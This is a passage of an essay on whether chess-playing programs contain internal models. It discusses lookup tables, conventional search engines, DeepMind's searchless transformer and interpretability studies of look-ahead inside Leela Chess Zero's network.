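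To apply this argument, a tester has to know that the program plays well in positions it could not have stored. Suppose a program has stored good moves for half the positions the tester might choose, and finds a good move in the others one time in ten by luck. Its chance of a good move in a randomly chosen position is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55, so its chance of finding 20 in a row is 0.55^20, or about 6 in a million. The openings of ordinary games are a poorer test because the same positions recur, and a program can store moves for them.

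Block anticipated the objection about size. He mainly answers that the machine need only be logically possible, because he is attacking a claim about what the word "intelligence" means. He adds that it might be physically possible if matter somewhere in the universe were infinitely divisible. These answers may succeed against a definition, but they do not help explain how an actual chess program works. The argument for internal models relies only on the claim that no program of feasible size can play well using only stored moves, and a machine made of infinitely divisible matter would not refute that claim.

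Another of Block's answers is more relevant. He points out that his machine is designed to perform perfectly, whereas people misread sentences, get bored and ramble. A machine that only had to do as well as most people could combine a fairly small number of stored conversations with a "bag of tricks" like those in ELIZA, an early program that imitated a psychiatrist by reacting to keywords. Block admits that these methods only delay the explosion in size, but thinks they might delay it long enough.

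World-class chess also falls short of perfect play, so a program might attempt it by storing opening moves, using tablebases for the endings, and relying on tricks in between. But most of the difficult decisions come in between, and the Stockfish match suggests that the tablebases add little to a strong program. The program therefore avoids the objection about size only by relying on its tricks, and according to premise 2 of the argument, no manageable set of tricks is good enough.

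Some philosophers have responded to Block by adding a size limit to the Turing test. Drew McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, describes a proposal by Dowe and Hajek that a program must also be of reasonable size, so that it has to compress information about the world. Block objected to an earlier proposal of this kind because it sets a condition on how the program works and so no longer judges by behaviour alone. That is a fair point about definitions, but a program's size is much easier to check than the rest of its internal workings.

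### A model in the maker

One could still defend the link between good play and models by arguing that, even if the table has no model, something that had one must have produced it. De Man's generator contains the rules of chess and applies them backwards and forwards billions of times. Block argues similarly that all the intelligence his conversation machine exhibits is that of its programmers, and that if it makes a clever pun, one of them thought of it.

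We know that people built the actual chess tablebases by calculating the consequences of moves in advance, but not every possible table has to be made that way. Block notes that a cosmic accident could produce his machine without any programmers, and that it would be just as unintelligent. A more realistic exception is MENACE, the matchbox machine, whose beads recorded the results of past games that nobody had calculated in advance. A table can therefore reflect the consequences of actions either because someone calculated them or because they were recorded after they happened.

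McDermott objects to sharply distinguishing the table from its maker. If a computer program modeled a human mind, an automatic procedure could compute the program's response to every possible input in advance and store the results, without any person composing the replies. McDermott regards the table as an "optimized" version of the program, and argues that anyone who credits the program with mental states should credit the table with them too.

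This argument does not carry over to transition models, even if it holds for mental states. Imagine a chess program that looks ahead, and a table that stores the move the program would choose in every position. Let p be a position and p′ the position after the program's preferred move. If the program is altered so that it wrongly evaluates p′ as lost, it will choose a different move in p, provided it has a better alternative. Altering the table's entry for p′ does not change its move in p, because no entry depends on any other. The program and the table would also respond differently to a change in the rules, as minimax and the table do in tic-tac-toe.

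The move table does not contain the transition model that its maker used, even though the two play identically. A real tablebase is an intermediate case. The program that consults it compares the positions one move ahead, so changing the stored value of p′ can change the move chosen in p. Beyond that move, the program relies on calculations that the generator has already finished.

The same distinction applies to neural networks. DeepMind's network learned from the judgements of Stockfish, which uses a transition model to look ahead. That training could have given the network something like Stockfish's model, or taught it only which features of a position go with a good result.

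### What can replace the table

Premise 1 holds in the limited sense that no program anyone can build plays world-class chess from storage alone. A program that plays at that level has to compress, but compression does not require a model. De Man's two files for four knights against two rooks contain about 25 billion bytes and cover more than 560 billion positions, or roughly a third of a bit per position. His method saves this space by using patterns in the stored values, such as long runs of the same result. The compressed files are no better than the full table at predicting what a move will do.

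Rules of thumb can compress a table much further. Shannon describes a machine that the Spanish engineer Torres y Quevedo built in 1914 to play king and rook against king. A table for this ending needs up to 249,984 entries for each side to move, one for every way of placing three pieces on different squares. His machine instead followed explicit rules and forced checkmate against any defence.

At the other extreme, a few pages of code containing the rules of chess and the minimax procedure specify perfect play in every position. That program is tiny compared with any table and has a complete transition model, but by Shannon's estimate it would take 10^90 years to choose a move. A practical program has to fit into memory and answer in time. It can do both by looking ahead a short way and estimating who is better, by relying on rules about the present position, or by combining the two. Premise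 1 gives no reason to prefer any of these approaches.

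## How far rules of thumb can carry a chess program

Conventional chess programs look a limited number of moves ahead and then estimate which side is better. Premise 2 of the argument for internal models is that no manageable set of rules of thumb does well across chess positions. Testing this premise means finding out how well a program can play using only the estimate, without looking ahead.

### How a conventional engine chooses a move

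A conventional engine stores the pieces on the 64 squares, the side to move, and a few facts the board doesn't show, such as whether each side may still castle. Its move generator then lists the available moves. For each piece, it applies the rule for how that piece moves, stops at the edge of the board or at a blocking piece, and records the squares the piece can reach. The engine tries each move on its stored board, rejects it if it leaves the engine's own king open to capture, and then undoes it.

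The search repeats this process on the resulting positions, then on the positions that follow those, down to some depth. Games are too long to follow to the end, so the engine stops and uses an evaluation function, a formula that scores the position it has reached. Shannon proposed one in the 1950 paper in which he rejected the dictionary of moves:

f = 200k + 9q + 5r + 3(b + n) + p − 0.5d + 0.1m

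The formula is a rule of thumb in which each letter stands for White's total minus Black's. The letters k, q, r, b, n and p count kings, queens, rooks, bishops, knights and pawns, d counts particular weaknesses among the pawns, and m counts available moves.

On its own, the formula makes serious mistakes. Suppose White's queen takes a pawn that another pawn protects. The capture raises White's score by one point, but once Black takes the queen, White is eight points worse off than before the exchange. Engines therefore keep searching past the planned depth until no important captures remain, and only then apply the formula.

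The engine passes the scores back to the current position by minimax, as in tic-tac-toe. A shortcut called alpha-beta pruning saves most of the work without changing the result. Suppose the engine has found that move A guarantees a score of at least +1. It turns to move B, and the first reply it examines leads to −3. The opponent could choose that reply or a better one, so B is worth at most −3, and the engine can drop it without examining other replies. If every position offers 30 moves and the engine looks three moves ahead for each side, plain minimax has to score 30^6 positions, or 729 million. Alpha-beta has to score only 2 × 30^3 − 1 = 53,999 if the engine always examines the best move first. Programmers therefore put a lot of effort into guessing which moves to examine first.

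According to *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024), most modern engines, including Stockfish, still follow this scheme but use a small, fast neural network as the evaluation function.

For such engines, the argument's conclusion is true but uninformative, because programmers wrote the state representation and the transition model into the code, where anyone can read them. An engine's strength is not evidence about them either, since a very weak engine with the same move generator has exactly the same transition model.

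### A habit that nobody wrote down

How a program plays is a poor guide to what it contains, even when people wrote all of its code. The philosopher Daniel Dennett heard the designer of a chess program criticise a rival: "It thinks it should get its queen out early." The description was useful because opponents could usually chase that queen around the board. But Dennett pointed out that nothing in the program meant anything like "I should get my queen out early".

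Cummins (1986), in *Inexplicit Information*, describes several ways a chess program could develop a habit of moving its queen early. Suppose the program considers its least valuable pieces first and turns to the queen only if no other move scores well enough. If its scoring rewards aggressive moves, which are rare in the opening, it will often reject all the other moves and reach the queen early, even though this procedure seems to guard against doing so. The habit then comes from the order in which the program does things. Alternatively, the program might have poor tactics for controlling the centre, which good opponents exploit until only the queen can protect its knights. In that case, the habit comes partly from the opponents and might disappear against weaker ones.

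Cummins also imagines a program that does contain the instruction to bring the queen out early. He argues that even this program executes the rule without representing it, much as a rubber band stretches when pulled. But he adds that the program does represent the positions of the pieces, because it builds and uses a record of the board. It therefore has a state representation, whatever makes it bring the queen out early.

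The same caution applies to apparent foresight. A program that gives up a pawn and wins because of it ten moves later may have calculated the whole line, or it may have used a scoring formula that adds points for attacking chances against the enemy king, which often lead to gains later. A tester can check by changing a detail of the position so that the sacrifice fails only at the end of the line. A program that calculated that far should now choose another move, while one relying on a formula that ignores the detail will still give up the pawn.

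### A network trained on Stockfish's judgements

The most serious challenge to premise 2 is the DeepMind network that reached a blitz rating of 2895 without search, described in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024). To build it, Ruoss and colleagues extracted about 530 million different positions from 10 million games on the chess site Lichess. Stockfish 16 then spent 50 milliseconds evaluating each legal move in every position, which produced 15.3 billion move values. This would have taken about 24 years without running in parallel. The researchers released the results as a dataset called ChessBench.

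Stockfish gives its scores in hundredths of a pawn. The researchers converted each score c into a percentage chance of winning:

w = 100 / (1 + e^(−0.00368c))

An advantage of one pawn (c = 100) gives a winning chance, w, of about 59 per cent. The network was trained to predict, from a position and a move, which of 128 equal bins between 0 and 100 contains w. During a game, an ordinary program lists the legal moves, the network estimates w for each, and the program plays the move with the highest estimate.

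Memorised positions cannot explain the results. The researchers tested the network on positions from 1,000 games played in a later month, and 85.3 per cent of them were absent from the training data. Most of the others came from the first few moves of the game. They also used 10,000 Lichess puzzles, only 1.33 per cent of which started from a position in the training data. The network found every move of the solution in 95.4 per cent of the puzzles.

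Ruoss and colleagues also held a tournament in which each pair of programs played 400 games. The entrants included AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine based on AlphaZero's design. Both normally combine a network with Monte Carlo tree search, which explores the moves the network rates highly and uses the results to choose which moves to explore next.

| Program | Search during play | Tournament rating | Puzzles solved |
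|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's 270-million network | No | 2299 | 95.4% |
| AlphaZero, position scores only | No | 1992 | 82.0% |
| AlphaZero, 400 simulations per move | Yes | 2470 | 95.6% |
| Leela, position scores only | No | 2418 | 95.9% |
| Leela, 400 simulations per move | Yes | 2858 | 99.6% |
| Stockfish, 50 milliseconds per legal move | Yes | 2711 | 99.8% |

The two rows for Leela use the same network, so the difference of 440 points comes from the search. Under the Elo formula, the version with search should take about 93 per cent of the points against the version without it. Search therefore still adds a great deal of strength, but the networks without search play far better than anyone would expect of a formula like Shannon's.

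The network's rating depends on its opponents. It scored 2895 in 174 blitz games against people on Lichess, but only 2299 against other programs there. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that people resign lost games while programs play on, that the two groups rarely meet and so their ratings may not be comparable, and that programs punish the network's occasional tactical mistakes more severely. A forum post, *Skepticism About DeepMind’s “Grandmaster-Level” Chess Without Search*, questioned the label "grandmaster level" because the network had played relatively few games, all against people who had chosen to challenge a bot. The critic withdrew the objection after one of the researchers replied with results, unpublished at the time, showing that the network had beaten a grandmaster 6–0 in blitz and lost only 2 of 365 games against people. But another commenter pointed out that a program without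 search gains nothing from extra thinking time, so a blitz result does not carry over to slow games, in which people can calculate more.

Other developers have had similar success. Leela Chess Zero's *How well do Lc0 networks compare to the greatest transformer network* (2024) reports that the project's latest networks beat DeepMind's on difficult puzzles, also without search. Monroe and Chalmers trained a network of 243 million parameters that chooses a move in a single pass, without scoring each legal move separately. They estimate its rating at 2347, compared with 2299 for DeepMind's network on the same scale, and it needs about a thirtieth of the computation.

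A network can even recognise features of a position that a deep search misses. Monroe and Chalmers describe a game in which Stockfish searched 11 billion positions and evaluated its own as easily winning, although its opponent had found a fortress, a defensive arrangement that the stronger side cannot break down. Their network gave the only drawing move a probability of 92.8 per cent and rated a draw the most likely result. Attempts to break a fortress can go on for a very long time without progress, so recognising the pattern is more useful here than calculating the moves.

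### Where the network goes wrong

Several of the weaknesses that Ruoss and colleagues list concern what happens over a series of moves. The network receives the current position but not the earlier ones, so it cannot detect when a position is about to occur for the third time, which would allow a player to claim a draw. The researchers added a check that scores any move causing such a repetition as a draw, at 50 per cent, but the network still cannot plan ahead to avoid being forced into a repetition.

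It can also fail to finish a won game. If several moves all lead to a forced checkmate, they fall into the highest bin and look equally good. In one game, a smaller version of the network could have forced mate in three moves but chose a move that led to mate in five. The longer mate would still win if the network followed it through, but it might start towards a different mate on the next turn, and each switch gives it another chance to make a mistake. To prevent this, the researchers let Stockfish choose among the top five moves whenever the network rated all of them above 99 per cent and Stockfish agreed. The program that played on Lichess therefore played without search in almost every position still in doubt, but relied on Stockfish's search to finish games it was already winning.

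The tactical mistakes are harder to correct. Most of the network's losses to other programs came from a single blunder. In one game that chess masters analysed, it captured a knight with a rook and judged its own position better, while Stockfish preferred White. On the very next move, the network's judgement reversed and agreed with Stockfish. White had done nothing more surprising than recapture the rook. If the network had worked out that reply and judged the resulting position as it did a move later, it should have scored the capture lower in the first place. (It won the game anyway.)

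The network also does not match Stockfish overall, and Ruoss and colleagues do not know whether a larger one would. They warn that opponents might find weaknesses by playing it repeatedly, since it nearly always makes the same move in the same position.

### Why "no search" does not mean "no look-ahead"

The consequences of a move can still affect a program's choice when the program has no search procedure. For example, Stockfish's searches shaped the network's training data, although that alone gives the network no more look-ahead than a stored table has.

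Scoring every legal move also resembles a very short search; Monroe and Chalmers describe it as "emulating a search of depth 1". Whether it involves a transition model depends on the version. Ruoss and colleagues trained one type of network to score positions instead of moves. To play with it, a program has to apply the rules of chess to each legal move and give the network the resulting position, so the transition model is in the code around the network. The main type receives only the current position and the name of a move, so any calculation of what the move does to the board must happen inside the network. Small versions of both types played equally well when trained on the same amount of data. The main type either computes the effects of a move or has learned some substitute that is just as good for judging the move.

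A network can play chess well without having learned the complete rules. Ruoss and colleagues tested how often a network that scores moves would choose a legal one if it could pick any of the 1,968 moves in its notation, and it did so in only 0.5 per cent of ordinary test positions. The training data contained no illegal moves, so the network had not learned to score them low. It can still play well because a separate program that contains the rules gives it only legal moves to score. Another network, which they trained to predict Stockfish's best move, chose a legal move 99.5 per cent of the time.

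Look-ahead could also take place inside the network. An early layer might represent the result of a move, a later one the reply, and a third the move after that, without any procedure that an observer would recognise as search. Ruoss and colleagues compared networks with different numbers of layers but the same number of parameters. The 2-layer network solved 54.7 per cent of the puzzles and the 4-layer network 40.5 per cent, compared with 79.5 per cent for 8 layers, 81.3 for 16 and 79.5 for 32. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that extra layers may let a network carry out the repeated steps that a search needs. The results are consistent with this, but extra layers also help with tasks that involve no look-ahead, because they let a network combine simple features into more complicated ones. Researchers have since looked for look-ahead directly in one of Leela's networks and report finding it.

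### Unfamiliar positions

If a network has learned rules that apply to any position, it should be able to handle positions unlike those in its training data. In October 2025, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár tested this in *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*. They trained their own 270-million-parameter network on ChessBench to predict Stockfish's best move. Before training, they removed every position in which a player had more pieces of one kind than at the start of the game, such as three queens, or two bishops on squares of the same colour. They did not restrict the network to legal moves, so its choices would show whether it had learned the rules.

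All of the program's moves were legal in familiar kinds of positions. With extra pieces, 97.2 per cent were legal, and with two bishops on squares of the same colour, 97.6 per cent. Even in made-up extreme positions, with as many as 15 white knights and four white rooks, 90.2 per cent were legal. Neither a table of stored positions nor rules tied to the usual numbers of pieces could do this.

The quality of the moves declined more. On ordinary test positions, the network chose the move Stockfish ranked best 56.3 per cent of the time. This fell to about 30 per cent in positions with extra pieces or same-coloured bishops, and to 2 per cent in the positions full of knights. But the network did almost as well on puzzles with unfamiliar combinations of pieces as on ordinary ones, solving 54.7 per cent of them compared with 58.8 per cent. Mészáros and colleagues point out that puzzles have only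 one good move, while other positions may have several, so a move that differs from Stockfish's is not always a mistake.

The researchers also had the network play complete games of two chess variants. Chess960 keeps the rules of movement but shuffles the pieces behind the pawns at the start, which makes memorised openings useless. In Horde, White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing them all. The network played against five weakened versions of Stockfish, or a variant of Stockfish for Horde. It came third out of six at ordinary chess, 214 points above the second-weakest Stockfish, but fifth at Chess960, 24 points below the same opponent. It came last at Horde, although 96 per cent of its moves were legal.

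Its Lichess ratings were almost the same for ordinary chess (1550) and Chess960 (1571). Mészáros and colleagues suggest that people also rely on familiar openings and patterns, so shuffling the pieces hurts both the program and its human opponents, whereas Stockfish searches the same way from any starting position. Both ratings are about average on the site, so these tests do not show how DeepMind's much stronger network would perform at Chess960. Ruoss and colleagues tested only their smallest network, with 9 million parameters, at Chess960, and its rating against other programs fell from 2054 to 1539.

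So the rules of movement carried over to unfamiliar positions much better than good judgement did. This is some evidence for rules of thumb that depend on typical positions, but a program that looks ahead would also play badly if it couldn't reliably evaluate the unfamiliar positions it reached. Legal moves are not conclusive evidence of a transition model either. A player may not move a pinned piece, because that would expose the king to capture. In the unfamiliar puzzles, the network tried to move a pinned piece in only 4 of the 342 positions that contained one. It might have worked out what would happen to the king, or it might have learned to recognise a piece standing between its king and an enemy rook. In many of those positions, it may have moved another piece for unrelated reasons.

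If the network does use rules of thumb, a chess teacher may not recognise them. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues trained probes to detect six human ideas, such as control of the centre, in DeepMind's large network. Their best probes were right about 77 to 86 per cent of the time on standard positions, but accuracy fell to 50 to 65 per cent in the later layers. When they applied probes trained on standard chess to Chess960, accuracy dropped by 1 to 12 percentage points. They conclude that the network relies on memorised patterns and drifts away from human ways of thinking. A less dramatic explanation for the fall in the later layers is that the network no longer needs a general idea about the position once it has used that idea to score a particular move.

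### What human masters do

People argued about the same question for human players long before anyone built these networks. In the 1940s, the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot asked grandmasters and strong amateurs to think aloud while they chose a move. The grandmasters chose better moves, and they differed from the amateurs in how quickly they saw which moves were worth considering. They did not consider many more possibilities or look much further ahead.

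In *Perception in Chess* (1973), William Chase and Herbert Simon showed players a position for five seconds and asked them to rebuild it from memory. A master placed about 16 pieces correctly and a beginner about 4. When the pieces stood on random squares, the master's advantage almost disappeared. Chase and Simon concluded that masters recognise a very large number of familiar groups of pieces, and that these groups bring plausible moves to mind. Their theory gives rules of thumb a central role in strong play, but a player still has to calculate to check the moves that come to mind.

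In *Mind over Machine* (1986), the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart argued that beginners follow rules, while experts usually see what to do without following rules or calculating. They asked the international master Julio Kaplan to play chess at five seconds a move while adding up numbers he heard about one a second. He still more than held his own against a slightly weaker master. This suggests that very good moves can come without much conscious calculation. The experiment offers little evidence about unconscious calculation, and none about slow games. In a 2003 comparison of grandmasters' games, Christopher Chabris and Eliot Hearst found fewer and smaller mistakes when the players had more time, as one would expect if calculation helps.

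Dennett raised a more basic objection in *Higher Games*, published in MIT Technology Review. He argued that describing the world champion Garry Kasparov as playing by "insight" or "intuition" only means that Kasparov himself does not know how the good moves come to him. This description is not evidence that his brain works differently from Deep Blue, the search-based computer that beat him in 1997. Dreyfus could reply that it also does not show that Kasparov's brain performs a hidden search.

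DeepMind's network similarly leaves open whether premise 2 is true. It plays well without an explicit search procedure, at least in blitz. If it does this with rules of thumb alone, and so large a set of them still counts as manageable, premise 2 is false. If it works out some of the consequences of its moves between one layer and the next, premise 2 could still be true, and the network would have the internal model that the argument predicts. It could also do both, calculating a few forcing moves in some positions and relying on patterns in the rest. Its ratings and puzzle scores are compatible with all of these possibilities, so deciding between them requires examining its activations while it chooses a move.

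## Evidence of look-ahead inside a chess network

Leela Chess Zero can play without its usual tree search by choosing the move its network rates highest after a single pass. A bot playing this way has reached blitz and rapid ratings above 2600 on Lichess. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Erik Jenner and colleagues examined a slightly larger network from the same project and found signs that its choice of move depends on possible later moves. From here on, "Leela" means this network without search.

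### How Leela chooses a move

Leela keeps a separate list of 768 numbers for each of the 64 squares. It computes each initial list from the piece on that square, a fixed table of the squares that some piece could reach from there in one move, and a few facts about the whole position, such as castling rights. Leela therefore receives the state of the game and some of the geometry of chess as input.

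The lists then pass through 15 layers. Each layer contains 24 attention heads, which carry information between squares. A head assigns a weight to every ordered pair of squares (64 × 64 = 4,096 pairs), and the weight determines how much of the second square's information reaches the first. A feed-forward step then transforms each square's list separately.

After the last layer, Leela scores each move using only two lists of numbers, one for the square the piece leaves and one for the square it lands on. The program discards illegal moves and converts the remaining scores into probabilities. Jenner and colleagues suspected that Leela might also store information about later moves on the squares those moves involve, so they looked for it there.

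This version of Leela learned by imitating the results of searches guided by an earlier network. Like the DeepMind network trained on Stockfish's evaluations, it therefore learned from a system that looks ahead.

### Puzzles that need calculation

Many chess positions need no calculation, so Jenner and colleagues selected ones that probably do. They began with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with one winning move and a recorded line of best play for both sides. Every line includes at least the winning move, the opponent's reply and a follow-up move.

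The researchers filtered the puzzles with a much smaller chess network (390,000 parameters to Leela's 109 million). They discarded a puzzle if the small network gave any of the solver's moves a probability above 10 per cent, since rules of thumb might be enough to solve it. They also discarded it if Leela gave any of those moves less than 50 per cent, because a network that fails a puzzle may not represent the solution. The small network also had to give the opponent's reply at least 50 per cent, so that there was one predictable follow-up to look for. About 22,500 puzzles remained, 2.5 per cent of the original set.

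In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, the square in column g and row 6. Black has to take it with a pawn, and White then checkmates by moving a rook from d4 to h4. The knight move gives away a piece, so a rule that counts material would reject it. It is a good move only because of the rook move that follows.

### From h4 to g6

If Leela computes the rook move before it selects the knight move, interfering with the information about the rook move should make the knight move less likely. Jenner and colleagues tested this with a method called activation patching. They changed one detail of the position, ran Leela on the altered version and recorded its activations. Then they ran Leela on the original position, replaced the activations for a single square at one layer with those from the altered version, and let the computation continue. A large change in the output means that the square's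 activations held information that Leela was using and that differed between the two positions.

The alteration has to be chosen carefully, because a crude one would affect everything at once. For each puzzle, a program tried adding or removing a pawn, or moving another piece to an empty square, which usually gave a few hundred candidates. It kept only alterations that cut Leela's probability for the winning move to below 10 per cent while barely affecting the small network. In the example, the alteration is on h6, which lies on the column the rook attacks from h4. A piece there could block the mate without changing g6 or h4.

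The researchers measured the effect in log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of the winning move. Patching the square where the follow-up lands reduced the log odds by an average of 1.88 at layer 10, enough to lower a probability of 50 per cent to 13 per cent. For comparison, they took the square with the largest effect in each puzzle, excluding the altered square and the two squares where the solver's moves land. Patching that square reduced the log odds by an average of only 0.55, enough to lower 50 per cent to about 37 per cent. In the example, patching has its largest effect at h6 in an early layer, at h4 in the middle layers and at g6 near the end. That order fits a calculation in which the contents of h6 affect what a rook on h4 would achieve, and the result then affects the score of the knight move.

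Some part of the network must carry the information from h4 to g6. When the researchers patched the 360 attention heads one at a time, head 12 of layer 12 had by far the largest average effect. In 29.8 per cent of puzzles, the head's largest attention weight was the one that carries information from the landing square of the follow-up to the landing square of the first move. Setting that weight to zero reduced the log odds of the winning move by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. A reduction of 1.5 would lower a probability of 50 per cent to 18 per cent. Removing the head's other 4,095 weights together had much less effect. Leela has about 1.5 million such weights, so it is hard to attribute this large an effect from removing one of them to general damage.

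Other heads seem to compute the consequences of the follow-up. Jenner and colleagues found 22 heads whose weights match the moves of a knight, 27 that match a bishop and 29 that match a rook. In the example, their test would block the rook heads from carrying information out of h4, except back to d4, where the rook starts. Leela could still represent the rook's move to h4 but not what the rook attacks from there. They ran the test on puzzles with longer lines, so that the follow-up had further consequences. Blocking the heads for the right type of piece reduced the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60 per cent of these puzzles. Blocking heads for other pieces, or blocking a random square, made little difference.

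The researchers also trained a probe to read the follow-up from Leela's activations. Let h₁ be the list of numbers for the square where the first move lands, and h_y the list for any other square y. The probe gives each square the score

score(y) = (U h_y) · (V h₁),

where U and V are tables of weights that it learns from 70 per cent of the puzzles. The square with the highest score is its prediction of where the follow-up will land. In the example, a correct probe takes g6 as given and picks out h4. On the remaining puzzles, it was right 92 per cent of the time after layer 12. The same kind of probe was right only 15 per cent of the time on a copy of Leela with random weights, so the probe was not doing most of the work itself.

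In an interview on the AXRP podcast (episode 38.3), Jenner said he would not trust the probe alone as evidence of how the network works. The patching and blocking experiments show that Leela uses the information, but concluding that it looks ahead takes further argument. The case is persuasive because the probe and the experiments identify the same squares.

### A calculation or a memorised tactic

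The paper's conclusions are narrower than its title might suggest. Jenner and colleagues studied unusually difficult puzzles and do not claim that Leela looks ahead in every position. They followed one line of play in each puzzle, did not test whether Leela compares several lines, and cannot describe its whole algorithm. They also note that chess may favour look-ahead more than other domains do.

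The selection favoured puzzles in which the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually because it captures a sacrificed piece. These make up 83 per cent of the chosen puzzles, compared with 47 per cent of the original ones. In the other 17 per cent of the chosen puzzles, all the effects were weaker, and removing the single weight in head 12 did less than removing the other 4,095. Part of what the researchers found may therefore be a mechanism for handling sacrifices. The square of the opponent's reply had no special importance in any of the experiments, although a player who calculates has to consider the reply. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the replies in their puzzles may be too obvious to matter.

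A reader of Jenner's forum post *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* proposed a different explanation. Leela might have learned that a knight move to g6 is often good when the enemy king is on h8, a queen or bishop controls g8, and a rook can reach the h column. This tactic spans several moves, but recognising it takes no more calculation than recognising a fork in tic-tac-toe. The reader argued that real look-ahead is a general procedure for assessing the positions that likely moves would lead to.

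The experiments count against the simplest version of this explanation, in which a stored pattern connects the king, the queen and the rook directly to the knight move. In Leela the information passes through h4, where no rook yet stands, and the same rook heads serve in many different puzzles. But a more elaborate pattern could include a check for whether a rook on h4 would give mate, and it is hard to say how that differs from looking ahead. A participant in the discussion of *Evidence against Learned Search in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, a critical reply, made a similar point. The participant did not know what it would mean to classify Leela as either matching patterns or looking ahead, and preferred to argue about how its calculation is organised.

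The network's organisation matters to the argument about internal models because a network that passes information from a later move back to an earlier one is not relying on rules of thumb alone. But Leela may have learned to do this only for a limited collection of tactics, in which case its success gives little reason to expect look-ahead in other kinds of position.

### Longer lines and rival lines

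Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended the experiments to lines of five and seven moves, counting the opponent's replies, so the seventh move is the solver's fourth. Patching the square of the fifth move usually affected the choice of first move. A probe predicted the seventh move better from Leela than from a random network, but its accuracy was low, and Cruz thinks seven moves is near Leela's limit.

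The effects depended heavily on how the moves were related. A later move mattered most when the opponent had just captured the piece that the solver moved previously, as in the example. It mattered least when it captured the piece that the opponent had just moved. Cruz found this pattern between the first and third moves of a line and also between the third and fifth. This is evidence that Leela reuses a mechanism, since there would be no particular reason for separately memorised tactics to share the pattern. Head 12 of layer 12 also carried information back from later moves, especially in lines that ended in checkmate. Head 17 in the same layer contributed more in long lines that did not end in checkmate.

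Cruz also looked at 609 puzzles in which Leela gave each of two good first moves a probability of about one half. Patching the square of one line's follow-up often made the other line's first move more likely. Cruz takes this as evidence that Leela considers both lines. The result suggests that Leela processes both follow-ups, but it does not show that Leela compares them. The probabilities of all the moves must add up to one, so anything that makes one of the two leading moves less likely will make the other more likely.

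In an interview with AXRP, Jenner described a better test of whether Leela compares lines, though he and his colleagues tried it on only a few puzzles and did not publish it. Each puzzle had two ways to start a winning attack. When the researchers interfered with one, Leela still rated the position as winning. When they interfered with both, its estimate fell by more than the two separate effects combined. A network that takes the better of two lines should produce this result. If it instead added up separate signs of an attack, interfering with either one should lower the estimate somewhat.

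Neither study found a way to change the network's representation of future moves and predict its new move from that change. Jenner said that subtracting the direction a probe had found in the activations often made Leela play worse, but that random changes of the same kind did too. He had no results showing that adding information about a different future move made Leela switch to the corresponding first move. Cruz accepts that the experiments cannot distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

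### When the last layer overrules the solution

Elias Sandmann, Sebastian Lapuschkin and Wojciech Samek showed in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (revised 2026) that Leela does not always play the winning lines it finds. They read a provisional choice of move from every layer by setting the contributions of all later layers to zero and sending what remains to the part of the network that scores moves.

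The network's provisional choices resemble a series of chess habits. In one puzzle, the top-ranked moves were queen moves and then captures in the earliest layers, checks by layer 9, and a quiet rook move at layer 12. All of these moves lose, and the winning knight sacrifice ranked first only in the final output.

In other puzzles, a middle layer gives the right move and the final output does not. Using nearly the same filters as Jenner and colleagues, Sandmann and colleagues collected 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles, compared with 23,601 that Leela solved. In 87.3 per cent of the forgotten puzzles, the right line involves a sacrifice, and in 68.3 per cent Leela chose a quiet move instead. Nearly half end in checkmate. Leela has a second output that estimates who will win, and in 97 per cent of the forgotten puzzles it rated the position after the right move higher than the position after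 Leela's chosen move.

To test whether look-ahead had failed in these puzzles and the middle layers had found the right move by luck, the researchers repeated the earlier experiments. The landing square of the follow-up was again unusually important, and a probe could identify the follow-up in up to 79 per cent of forgotten puzzles, compared with 90 per cent of solved ones. Removing the same single weight in head 12 reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the forgotten puzzles. In 63.4 per cent of them, the right move was still ranked first after the last attention step, so the change usually came in the feed-forward step that follows, the last calculation before the moves are scored.

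To find out what was displacing the solution, Sandmann and colleagues used formulas from an old version of Stockfish that score things such as king safety and threats. For each layer, they calculated how much its favoured moves would change these scores. Early and middle layers favoured attacking moves, while later ones gave more weight to the safety of Leela's own king and to reducing the opponent's threats. The researchers then used ordinary positions instead of puzzles to find the direction in the activations that corresponded to caution about the opponent's threats, and shifted the activations of layer 13 the opposite way.

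This shift recovered 71.7 per cent of the 8,648 forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, Leela solved 519 it had previously failed and failed 129 it had previously solved, which raised its success rate from 88.6 to about 92.4 per cent. Shifts in random directions helped much less. But Leela also solved 34.4 per cent of the puzzles in the general set that no layer had solved before, so the shift did more than recover solutions Leela had already found. Puzzles usually reward attacking moves, so some of the improvement probably came from making Leela more aggressive in general.

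The training procedure did not encourage caution in these positions. When the researchers ran the search that produces Leela's training examples, the search put an average of 93.1 per cent of its weight on the right move. They conclude that Leela learned to prefer safe moves from ordinary games, where this is usually sensible, and that the preference carries over to rare positions where it is wrong. The same last layer helps on the puzzles that Leela solves. In a tournament between the provisional players, the version that stopped at the second-to-last layer was rated 1670, compared with 2268 for the full network.

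### A missed mate in one

*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes an even simpler failure in BT4, a different and stronger Leela network. White can checkmate at once by taking the h7 pawn with the queen. The network gave this move a probability of 28.8 per cent, below the 35.8 per cent it gave a pawn capture on g7. A conventional engine would not make this mistake, because it tries every legal move.

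Lin and colleagues approximated the network's layers with simpler ones, whose activity divides into features that people can often interpret. The mate works because White's bishop on d3 guards h7 and Black's rook does not defend it. When the researchers copied the feature for "defended by the opponent's rook" onto h7, the probability of the mate fell to 9.3 per cent. Strongly suppressing the features that represent the bishop's control of h7 reduced it to 0.7 per cent.

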